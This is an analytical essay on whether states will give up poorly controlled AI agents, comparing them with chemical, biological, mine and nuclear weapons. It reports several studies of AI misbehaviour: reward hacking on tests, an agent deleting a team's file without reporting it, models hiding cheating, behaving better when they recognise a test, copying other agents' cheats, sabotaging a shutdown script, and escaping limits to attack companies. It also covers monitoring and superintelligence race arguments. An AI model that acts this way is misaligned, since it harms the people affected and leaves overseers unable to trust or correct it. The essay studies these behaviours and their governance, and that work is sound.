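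### Cheating that tests can catch

Some faults in AI agents, such as reward hacking, are easy to see. An agent that reward hacks finds a shortcut that satisfies the scoring system without doing the job properly. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan on 1 December 2026, measures how often agents do this across 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an example in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

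Of the 20 models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least often, in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most often, in 62.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1% of runs. The rates for Google's newer Gemini 4 models ranged from 8.0% to 19.5%, and the rate for Grok 4.7 was 50.9%.

Companies sell these models for much the same work, so a gap this wide suggests that cheating depends largely on how each company trains its models, and that a company can reduce it. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) studied hacking exercises and also attributes the differences between models mainly to training. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it analysed sometimes tried to cheat, but that more capable models did not cheat consistently more or less than weaker ones.

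The lowest scores in the tracker are imprecise. Gray Swan averages the rates for its 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times. If an agent cheated in one run out of five in a single scenario and never in the other 24, its score would be 0.8%. A second round of tests could easily produce zero or 2%. For Opus 5.5, Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8%. Uncertainty of this size is too small to explain the gap between Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash, but it makes the order of the best few models unreliable.

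Even visible faults take work to catch. Models that had cheated did not reliably admit it when AISI asked whether they had done anything prohibited, and they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often left the cheating out. AISI therefore uses another AI model to screen the records and has people review them. It believes its published results contain no undetected cheating, but it cannot be certain, because its count includes only the cheating that was caught.

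### Behaviour that changes with the conditions

An AI agent gets much of its behaviour from training. Developers cannot list every situation in advance, and nothing guarantees that the agent will act the same way in those they leave out.

A single setting can hide a fault. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained two small models on medical advice, varying the share that was subtly harmful from none to all of it. Kaplan then asked them about unrelated matters, such as whether they would take resources that a task did not need. One of the models can reason step by step before answering. With the reasoning switched on, its answers were indistinguishable from those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of its training advice was harmful. A difference appeared only when the harmful share reached 90%.

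With the reasoning switched off, the same model got steadily worse as the harmful share rose. Operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save time and money, so a developer could test a model with full reasoning while customers run it with less or none. Kaplan deliberately damaged two small models, so the experiment shows that this kind of fault is possible but not how common it is.

Whether a fault shows can also depend on the type of task. Kaplan recounts a 2025 experiment in which MacDiarmid and colleagues gave more safety training, in the form of chats, to a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. The model then looked well behaved in chat tests but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

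Other agents can bring out a fault too. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated 94% of the time after they saw a teammate's cheat accepted. Most also copied a cheat labelled as rejected. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

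A developer who tested each of these agents alone would have greatly underestimated the problem, though the fault was not always hidden. When Vaid told agents that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, a third of them cheated in the first round, before seeing others do it.

### Models that recognise a test

A mine's timer works the same whether or not an engineer is watching. An AI model may behave differently when it is being tested, because many models can tell a test from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models do this. They compiled 746 records of chats and agents' work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked the models to identify which were tests.

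Each model's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones. These scores measure how well models recognize tests when asked directly, but a model in the middle of a task may never check whether it is being tested.

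A model's ability to recognise a test is a problem if it changes how the model acts. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment in November 2026 that gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into a shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when a sentence added at the start said that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

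The experiment took only a couple of days, the figures come from a single task, and the author calls them very tentative. If they hold up, an obvious test could understate this model's cheating almost fivefold. They also raise doubts about Fable 5.2's low score in Gray Swan's tracker, since some of those scenarios may look like tests too. Fable 5.2 hardly cheated on most of peralice's other traps, but it exploited flaws in a programming benchmark that nobody had built as a trap.

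OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found a gap in the opposite direction. All six models it compared did worse in safety tests than in real use, on long tasks where an agent runs into a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed the results a lot, and the direction depended on whether the description was correct. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose for the test.

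A test can exaggerate a fault as well as hide it. A model may behave worse in a test because it assumes its actions there have no real consequences. That assumption is dangerous when it is wrong, as it was in Anthropic's hacking incidents.

The evidence from robots is weaker but points towards hidden faults. In simulated robot control, *SayDo* (2026) found that the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of episodes where its reasoning suggested it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. This is only a correlation, and the episodes that looked most like tests may also have contained the most obvious dangers. In one episode, the model reasoned that it was in a test and that refusing might be the right answer, but it carried out the hazardous order.

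These results do not support a general rule that models behave better when they recognise a test. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied 37 open models and found that 24 could detect tests better than chance. It concluded that detecting a test, acting on that awareness and controlling it vary independently, so a developer cannot infer one from another. Developers have to measure the effect for each model, and it can change between versions, as it apparently did between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2.

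### What 300 clean runs prove

Suppose a developer runs an agent 300 times and sees no failures. If the agent fails with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of 300 clean runs is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with the result is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/300 = 1%.

After a large number n of runs without a failure, a developer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below roughly 3/n. About 300 such runs therefore give a bound of about 1%. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

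A bound of 1% is not very reassuring for software that many people use. An agent that handled a million daily tasks could still fail nearly 10,000 times a day. To lower the bound to one in a million, the developer would need three million clean runs.

The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. The Pentagon tested nearly 67,000 self-destructing mines and none stayed live. This implies that fewer than about one in 22,000 would stay live, but only on ground similar to the test sites.

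With an agent that recognises tests, the bound can become worthless. Suppose an agent never misbehaves when it recognises a test, but otherwise fails in a share q of runs. If it recognises all 300 tests, the developer will see 300 clean runs whether q is zero or 50%. If it recognises a share r of them, only the remaining runs carry any information about q, and the bound becomes

q < 3 / (300 × (1 − r)).

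If the agent recognises 90% of the tests, 30 informative runs remain and the bound is about 10%. If it recognises 99%, only three remain and the bound is about 100%, which rules out nothing. More tests of the same kind help only when the agent fails to recognise some of them, and the developer does not know how often that happens. Real agents are unlikely to avoid the fault in every test they recognise. Fable 5.2 still cheated in 7% of runs after being told about the benchmark, so a tester would have found the fault but underestimated how often it occurs.

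The runs may not be independent either. Every copy of a model has the same training and therefore the same hidden faults, whereas a leaky gas cylinder might have been the only bad one in its row. We may learn little more from three hundred runs on similar tasks than from a few on very different ones. If a rare condition arises in many places at once, many copies can fail together.

### What developers can do with software

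AI systems are nevertheless easier to study than the older weapons were. Nobody could repeat the leak at Sverdlovsk with the wind in another direction, but a developer can put hundreds of copies of a model in the same situation, change one sentence and compare the results. This is how peralice found the effect of mentioning a benchmark. After a failure, engineers can rerun the model from an earlier point and see whether it fails again. Gas officers and weapons biologists could also learn from accidents, but far more slowly, and the accidents usually hurt people.

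Developers can also make tests look more like real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compared GPT-5.2's real conversations with simulated ones and with a set of traditional tests, using three measures of how often the model showed signs of recognizing a test. The rates in the simulations were within 2.6 times those in real use, while the rates in traditional tests were much higher. A clean result from a simulation should therefore be more informative than one from a traditional test, though a simulation based on present use will contain few situations that have not come up yet.

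Wider searches help with that problem, but they also show that a developer can conclude little from fixing one known failure. Anthropic reported substantial progress on an early test in which models resorted to blackmail. Researchers then explored a broader range of simulated jobs where failures could do harm and found other worrying behaviour.

It is harder to tell whether a model has recognised a test when the model does not say so. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often Beam mentions being tested during safety tests and during ordinary traffic, but warns that silence does not prove the model is unaware. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, support this warning. They could distinguish tests from real use by reading the internal signals of six open models, yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign that it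 had recognised the test.

Reading internal signals is therefore one of the most promising ways to find a latent fault. In Kaplan's experiment, the signals moved steadily as the harmful share of the training rose, even while the answers looked normal. Anthropic uses similar methods before it releases a model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company's inspectors linked awareness of a test to a particular choice in 43% of the audit records for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema complains that the company gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, which a customer or regulator would need to know.

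One way to find out is to suppress the signal and see what the model does. Anthropic tried this on one model and found a moderate increase in misaligned behaviour, according to results quoted in *igor ivanov's shortform*. Recognising tests may have been reducing the model's misaligned behaviour, or suppressing the signal may have damaged something else.

Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, found evidence for the second possibility. They held 5,000 of a model's internal units at the levels they usually have when the model is not talking about a test. This cut such talk from between 12.6% and 51.8% of runs to at most 1.4%. One model also refused harmful requests less often, and about half of that drop occurred because the same units help produce refusals. An inspector who suppresses test awareness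 may thus weaken a model's caution directly and mistake the result for a hidden fault.

Monitoring agents in real use avoids part of this difficulty, because there is no test for the agent to recognise. It suits frequent, minor faults. A company can also compare its test results with what it sees in real use, as OpenAI has begun to do, to learn how far to trust the tests. But monitoring finds a fault only once the agent has started to misbehave, so if the first failure could cause serious damage, the monitor has to stop the agent before that damage is done.

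### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators now have much closer access to AI companies than any foreign inspector had to the Soviet biological programme. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six people from the evaluation group METR access similar to its employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with four groups, including METR. The groups publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

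Giving independent observers an employee's access helps most against concealment. Such an observer at Sverdlovsk could have learned about the failed filters within days, and the local doctors might then have known what they were treating. At an AI company, an observer can learn of incidents the company would rather not publish and check that its published test results match its records. The companies still decide whom to admit and what to show them, and the agreements describe no law that requires the companies to continue the arrangement.

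Access helps less with latent faults. Outsiders may think of tests that the staff overlooked, and they have less reason to accept a convenient result, but they are testing the same models. Apollo Research, one of the groups now working with OpenAI, found no extreme misalignment in preliminary tests of an Anthropic model, according to the passage quoted by ivanov. But the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo did not think it could learn much without substantial further experiments. Heidari and colleagues recount that Apollo declined to issue an assessment. This was more useful than a clean report because Anthropic learned that the tests could not settle the question, though it still did not learn whether the model was safe to release.

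## Whether the reasons for giving up these weapons apply to AI agents

People who find a fault in an AI agent still have to decide what to do about it. Armies ordered more gas even after they saw it blow back over their own trenches in 1915. The United States gave up germ weapons in 1969, although these had never gone wrong in battle. The table compares the cases, and its last row describes AI agents as of early December 2026.

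| Weapon | Whom loss of control harmed | How soon it showed | Could engineers fix it? | Was there a substitute? | Outcome | Later reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in the world wars | The user's own soldiers | Minutes | Largely, by firing it in shells | Yes, high explosive and incendiaries | Treaty against its use in 1925, full ban in 1993 | Italy and Japan used gas in the 1930s |
| Gas in Iraq and Syria | Iraqi soldiers, Syrian civilians | Minutes | Partly, by choosing the day | Only in part | Both governments kept using it | Yes, after Iraq's defeat and Assad's fall |
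| American germ weapons | Laboratory staff | Days | No | Yes, nuclear weapons | Renounced in 1969 | No |
| Soviet germ weapons | People near the plant | Days, but officials hid the cause for 13 years | No, so the government moved the plant | Yes, nuclear weapons | Kept in secret until the Soviet collapse | Washington says Russia still has a programme |
| Anti-personnel mines | Mostly civilians | Years | Partly, with timers | Partly, guns and artillery | Most states renounced them from 1997; the United States kept those with timers | Five states left the ban in 2025 and 2026 |
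| Tactical nuclear weapons | Nobody, as far as anyone knows | No confirmed loss | Yes, with guards and locks | Yes, accurate conventional weapons | Washington and Moscow withdrew most of them in 1991 and 1992 | Partly, since 2023 |
| AI agents | Outside companies and public bodies | Hours to months | Partly, so far | Not for agents in general | Developers paused, made repairs and resumed | Too early to tell |

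Whether a state had a substitute predicts the outcome better than any other column in the table. The United States had nuclear weapons when it gave up biological weapons, and accurate conventional weapons when it gave up nuclear artillery shells. Many of the governments that renounced mines did not expect to need them. The harm a weapon had caused predicts very little. Gas and Soviet anthrax both stayed in service after deadly accidents, while thousands of nuclear warheads were scrapped although no theft had been confirmed.

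The Soviet germ programme is the main exception, because Moscow had the same substitute as Washington and expanded the programme anyway. Many Soviet officials believed that the Americans had not stopped, and a similar fear of lacking a weapon that a rival had later led Russia's neighbours to bring back mines. There are too few cases, with several reasons in each, to treat the pattern as a law. But it suggests that a state weighs the danger of a weapon against what else it could use and what its rivals have.

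### A simple decision rule

The comparison can be written as a formula. Let p be the chance of losing control of a weapon, V its value when it works, and L the loss if it gets loose. Let S be the value of the best substitute, and D the cost of lacking something a rival has. A state keeps the weapon if

(1 − p)V − pL > S − D.

The left side is what the state can expect from keeping the weapon, and the right side is what it can expect from giving it up. Rearranging gives the highest risk the state will accept:

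p < (V − S + D) / (V + L).

The numbers in this example are invented to show how the rule behaves. Suppose V is 10 and L is 50, so the harm from losing control would be five times the weapon's value. If a good substitute exists (S = 8) and no rival has the weapon (D = 0), the limit on acceptable risk is 2/60, or about 3%. If the substitute is poor (S = 2) and a rival does have the weapon (D = 10), the limit is 18/60, or 30%, which is nine times as high even though the weapon is equally dangerous in both cases.

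L includes only the harm that the decision-makers care about. Saddam Hussein seems to have cared very little about gas drifting over his own conscripts. If L is zero, S is 2 and no rival has the weapon, the limit is 8/10. A ruler like that would therefore keep a weapon even if it went wrong in three attacks out of four.

Leaders also have to act on their estimate of p, and a latent fault makes that estimate too low. Suppose the true chance of losing control is 10%, but tests reveal only a fifth of it, roughly the understatement that one small experiment found for Claude Fable 5.2. The leaders then estimate p at 2% and expect 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 50 = 8.8 from keeping the weapon. That is more than the 8 they expect from the good substitute, so they keep the weapon. Its true expected value is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, half that of the substitute.

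The same hidden fault would not change the decision of the state with a poor substitute and an armed rival, because that state would knowingly accept a 10% risk. Better testing therefore matters most to governments that could do without the weapon.

Nobody can measure V or D, so a historian can make the rule fit almost any decision by choosing their values afterwards. The rule also treats loss of control as a single kind of event, although AI agents' failures have ranged from a false police tip to a break-in at a security company. It is most useful for finding where people disagree, because those who agree about how dangerous AI is may still disagree about substitutes or rivals.

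### Why states might hold back

Gas and mines could still be useful to an army that had lost control of them. Gas that drifted off target could force the enemy into masks, and a forgotten mine could stop a patrol. But an AI agent ordered to plan an air campaign is useful only if it plans the campaign its commander wants. Losing control of the agent therefore removes the reason for having it, as well as doing harm.

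This is a good argument against an agent that often disobeys, but a weaker one against an agent that disobeys once in a thousand tasks. Commanders put up with soldiers who are less reliable than that. Self-interest also gives a commander as much reason to demand a better agent as to give up agents altogether.

A stronger argument concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. The usual case for an American race to build it is that the first country to succeed would gain a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts this for the sake of argument. It argues that a system able to overpower every army could also overpower the country that built it, so losing control of it would threaten that country's survival.

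They also argue that the same assumption makes loss of control more likely. If AI improved gradually, rivals would have time to catch up, steal the research or attack the project, so no country would get a decisive lead. Such a lead requires very rapid improvement, perhaps because AI systems are designing their successors, which would leave engineers the least time to develop new ways of controlling them. A race makes this worse by drawing money and people away from research on control. In the decision rule, if V rises this far, L must rise too, and p probably does as well.

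Gas seldom reached the rulers who ordered its use, but no ruler could expect to be safe from an uncontrolled superintelligence. Superintelligence is therefore the clearest case in which self-interest alone might restrain a government.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that two rival states face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back as long as the other does. They illustrate this with made-up payoffs: each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both build, and if only one builds, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability q, its expected payoff is 10q from holding back and 2q + (1 − q) from building. Holding back is better whenever q is above 1/9, or about 11%. They therefore think inspections could support a treaty even if they were far from perfect.

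The result depends heavily on the payoff of 2 for building alone. If building alone paid 9, each state would need to be more than 50% confident that the other would not build. If it paid more than 10, building would be the better choice whatever the rival did. A government that trusts its engineers to keep control will put that payoff well above 2, so the underlying disagreement in this debate may be about p.

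Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, also expect a race to endanger everyone in it, but they doubt that states will hold back voluntarily and expect rivals to force them to. A state that saw a rival close to superintelligence would fear both that the rival would lose control of the system and that it would keep control. It would therefore sabotage the project by hacking it or, in the extreme, bombing its data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The threat lowers V, because a project that a rival will probably wreck is worth less to its owner.

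Katzke and Futerman list the same kind of attack among the dangers of a race, since it could start a war between nuclear powers. They are probably right that it would be a risky way to keep the peace. Sabotage also depends on noticing a rival's progress in time, and an AI that has begun to improve itself gives off no physical trace like the fallout from a bomb test. Nuclear progress was much easier to notice, as an essay from West Point's Modern War Institute points out. In 1949 American and British aircraft caught radioactive particles from the first Soviet bomb test on paper filters, and even then some officials in Washington refused to believe it.

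Some recent work is more hopeful about agreement. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a game theory model to study a moratorium on superintelligence and finds that it can serve a state's own interest under certain conditions. The paper identifies the harm from losing control as the key variable and reports signs that governments' estimates of that harm are rising. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that no state benefits when a rival loses control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share what it learns about alignment. The United States had the same reason to share its device for securing warheads with the Soviet Union. Such sharing lowers p for everyone, which makes the world safer but also gives states less reason to stop.

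Almost all of this argument concerns superintelligence. The agents that broke into companies in 2026 did harm that a government could easily tolerate, so a state could accept the argument and still keep such agents.

### Why they might keep agents anyway

Even a state that fears losing control of superintelligence may build it because it fears a rival more. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States believes that it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and that there is a 20% chance China will build it if the United States does not. If American leaders consider a Chinese success as bad as an uncontrolled system, they will build, since 10% is less than 20%. If an agreement reduced the chance of a Chinese project to below 10%, leaders who cared only about avoiding disaster would choose not to build.

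Hendrycks and colleagues also fear that rivalry could lead officials to tolerate a double-digit risk. They contrast this with the Manhattan Project, where some scientists worried that the first atomic bomb test might set fire to the atmosphere, and the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million. A state with a poor substitute and an armed rival would need an L of about six million in the decision rule, instead of 50, to be that cautious. A number that large may be appropriate for the end of humanity, which Compton had in mind, but governments have seldom acted as if they used one.

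War would probably make states even less cautious. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) proposes that even conflicts in which the great powers do not fight each other make states more likely to deploy poorly controlled AI, and to give it dangerous powers where people cannot easily catch its mistakes. The paper presents this as a hypothesis, with less evidence than for the other risks it studies. The history of the older weapons provides some evidence, since Iraq released gas when the wind was blowing towards its own troops, and Ukraine suspended the mine ban while it was losing ground.

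AI also has no substitute, whereas nearly every weapon that states gave up for good had one. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan 2025), a working paper on why rivals fail to cooperate, compares AI with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons on eight points, from strategic value to the warning time governments have, and finds AI the least favorable to arms control on all eight. Dasdan argues that conventional weapons could serve most of the military purposes of gas, germs and even nuclear bombs, but a country that gave up AI would have nothing to replace it with in its army or its economy.

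The comparison is too one-sided in places. Dasdan calls the barriers to building advanced AI low, but puts the cost at hundreds of millions of dollars, which few organisations can afford. Nuclear weapons supposedly have conventional substitutes, but the nuclear powers have never behaved as if they did. Dasdan's main practical evidence is the war in Ukraine, where both sides went from dozens of drones to thousands a month within two years, despite long international discussions about regulating such weapons. This shows how quickly an arms race can outpace diplomacy, but it is weaker evidence about loss of control, because people still steered most of the drones.

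The point about the economy is much harder to answer. An army could lock up its gas shells without affecting anyone's job, and economies never came to depend on mines or germ weapons either. AI agents write software and do office work, so a government that wanted to give them up would face companies and voters who depended on them. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how that dependence could grow through a series of sensible decisions to save time or money, until people have lost the skills to take the work back. S would fall year by year as the people who could replace the agents became less able to do the work.

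Verification is a further obstacle, because a treaty reduces D only if each side can tell that the other is complying. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, recall that a 1987 treaty banned one of two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off. No comparable test exists for AI, because researchers cannot yet read a model's internal workings well enough to convince one another, let alone a suspicious government. Scharre and Lamberth add that a state could pass an inspection and then change the software once the inspectors left.

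Inspectors may be able to monitor chips instead of software, though, because training the most advanced models takes very large data centres full of chips that only a few companies can make. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, cites Baker's argument that governments could check compliance about as well as they have with nuclear weapons if they monitored the chips and developed the methods in advance. Monitoring chips works better for enforcing limits on training new models than on using existing ones, because anyone with a copy of a finished model can run it on far fewer chips.

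The last reason is that the faults in AI agents look repairable. In 1969 nobody expected to produce a microbe that was easier to control, but AI companies made repairs after their agents' break-ins and soon went back to work. A leader who expects p to fall soon has little reason to give up the technology now. Some of the repairs did fix the faults, but training an agent until it passes a test may remove only the visible part of a fault. A leader deciding whether to continue cannot tell this from a full repair, whereas armies could at least see whether a gas shell had landed where they aimed it.

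### Objections to comparing AI with weapons

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, call comparing AI with weapons a "category error" because arms control counts and limits objects, while AI is a general capability. The same model can write a legal brief and help with a hacking campaign, and an inspector would see no difference between the two uses. They expect China to cheat on any treaty and the United States to obey it. They advise denying chips and other inputs to rivals and moving as fast as possible.

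Dodge and Hochberg disclose that Claude largely wrote the part of their article that contains this objection to counting. The objection is still sound, but a state can give something up without a treaty or a count, as Nixon did with germ weapons. Dodge and Hochberg also cite a 2025 experiment by Palisade Research in which an OpenAI model sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when it was instructed to allow the shutdown. They take this as a sign of how important it is to control the spread of AI. The result is also a reason to doubt that moving fast is safe. They do not really address that doubt, since keeping chips from China would not make an American model obey.

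Dumbacher (2025) objects in *The Path of Most Resistance* that advanced AI is information technology and that governments will treat it accordingly. States have made binding treaties about things that cause physical destruction, such as chemical weapons and nuclear bombs, but have at best cooperated informally on the internet, the radio spectrum and automation. The harm from information technology is hard to see and its uses are varied, so leaders feel less urgency about limiting it.

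This is persuasive as a forecast for AI in general, but less so for AI that controls weapons, which Dumbacher lists separately among the physical technologies. States have so far produced only a political declaration on such AI, which suggests that military value discourages treaties at least as much as the difference between physical and digital harm does. Leaders might also classify AI differently if an AI system caused visible deaths.

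The nuclear comparison attracts the most criticism, partly because writers on AI use it so often. Hatz, who reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, lists the usual objections: AI is digital, private companies lead its development, it changes quickly, and people disagree about how dangerous it is. There was much less room for disagreement about the danger of the bomb after Hiroshima. Fujimoto and Benz acknowledge several of the same differences but still want arms control for military AI. They suggest that governments, which are not ready to negotiate limits, could begin by exchanging information.

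Hatz defends the comparison by arguing that it can be useful even where it fails. In 1946 the United States proposed putting dangerous nuclear work under international control, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan as a way to preserve an American lead. Anyone who proposes freezing AI development while one country is ahead can learn from that failure, regardless of the technical differences between reactors and data centres.

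The Modern War Institute essay notes that keeping nuclear weapons safe means controlling people, through locks and chains of command, while keeping AI safe also means controlling the system itself, which might outwit its makers. This may be the most important difference for loss of control, since none of the older weapons could outwit their makers. The comparison with those weapons is therefore better evidence about how governments weigh a danger against an advantage than about how hard AI will be to control.

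### Giving up some agents and keeping others

States can give up AI agents they cannot control without giving up AI altogether. Scharre and Lamberth observe that a promise of "no AI" would be as vague as a promise of "no industrialization" would have been in the 1890s. But governments of that period tried to limit particular industrial products, such as exploding bullets and poison gas, and sometimes succeeded. The 1990s ban on lasers that permanently blind people was easier to accept because armies could keep lasers that only dazzle. The United States similarly gave up persistent mines but kept mines with timers.

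The equivalent for AI would be to keep bounded agents and reject open-ended ones. A bounded agent has a fixed job, a limited set of tools and an end time. An open-ended agent chooses its own intermediate goals, can acquire new tools or computing power, and runs until it decides it has finished. Most real agents fall between the two.

Both papers on the superintelligence race make a similar distinction, though at a much higher level of ability. Katzke and Futerman think arms control for AI in general would fail because AI's civilian and military uses are so hard to separate. They are more optimistic about a treaty limited to superintelligence projects, because these would be easier to distinguish and no economy depends on them yet. They would leave narrower military systems, such as autonomous drones, to separate agreements. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to tell destabilising projects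 apart from ordinary AI services, partly so that nobody bombs a data centre that only runs such services.

This choice largely answers the objection that AI has no substitute. AI in general has none, but a set of bounded agents directed by people may be a very good substitute for an open-ended agent. A good substitute raises S in the decision rule. If bounded agents can do 80% of the work, the limit for a state with no rival to fear returns to 3%.

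Drawing the line in practice would be hard. Scharre and Lamberth find that complete bans have usually lasted better than rules that forbid a weapon only in some circumstances. Early limits on submarines and bombers collapsed in wartime because navies and air forces could not or would not keep to the permitted targets. A limit on an agent's freedom looks worryingly similar, and an operator could break it by changing a few lines of instructions.

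States could get around this problem by regulating something that outsiders can see. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that states worried about swarms of small armed drones could ban all small armed drones, regardless of how capable their software is. For agents, the visible features might be the size of the data centre used to train them or the weapons connected to them. Such a rule would cover some harmless systems and miss some dangerous ones, but governments would have a better chance of enforcing it.

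An agent can also escape its limits, as some did in 2026 when they attacked real companies during hacking exercises. A mine cannot override its timer, but a limit on an agent is that dependable only if something other than the agent enforces it.

The hardest problem is that open-ended agents may turn out to be much more useful. If their value, V, tripled to 30 while the loss from an accident and the value of bounded agents stayed the same, the highest acceptable risk would rise from 3% to 22/80, or about 28%, even without a rival. States would find it easiest to reject open-ended agents while bounded ones could still do nearly the same work, so improving bounded agents may encourage restraint as much as negotiating a ban would.
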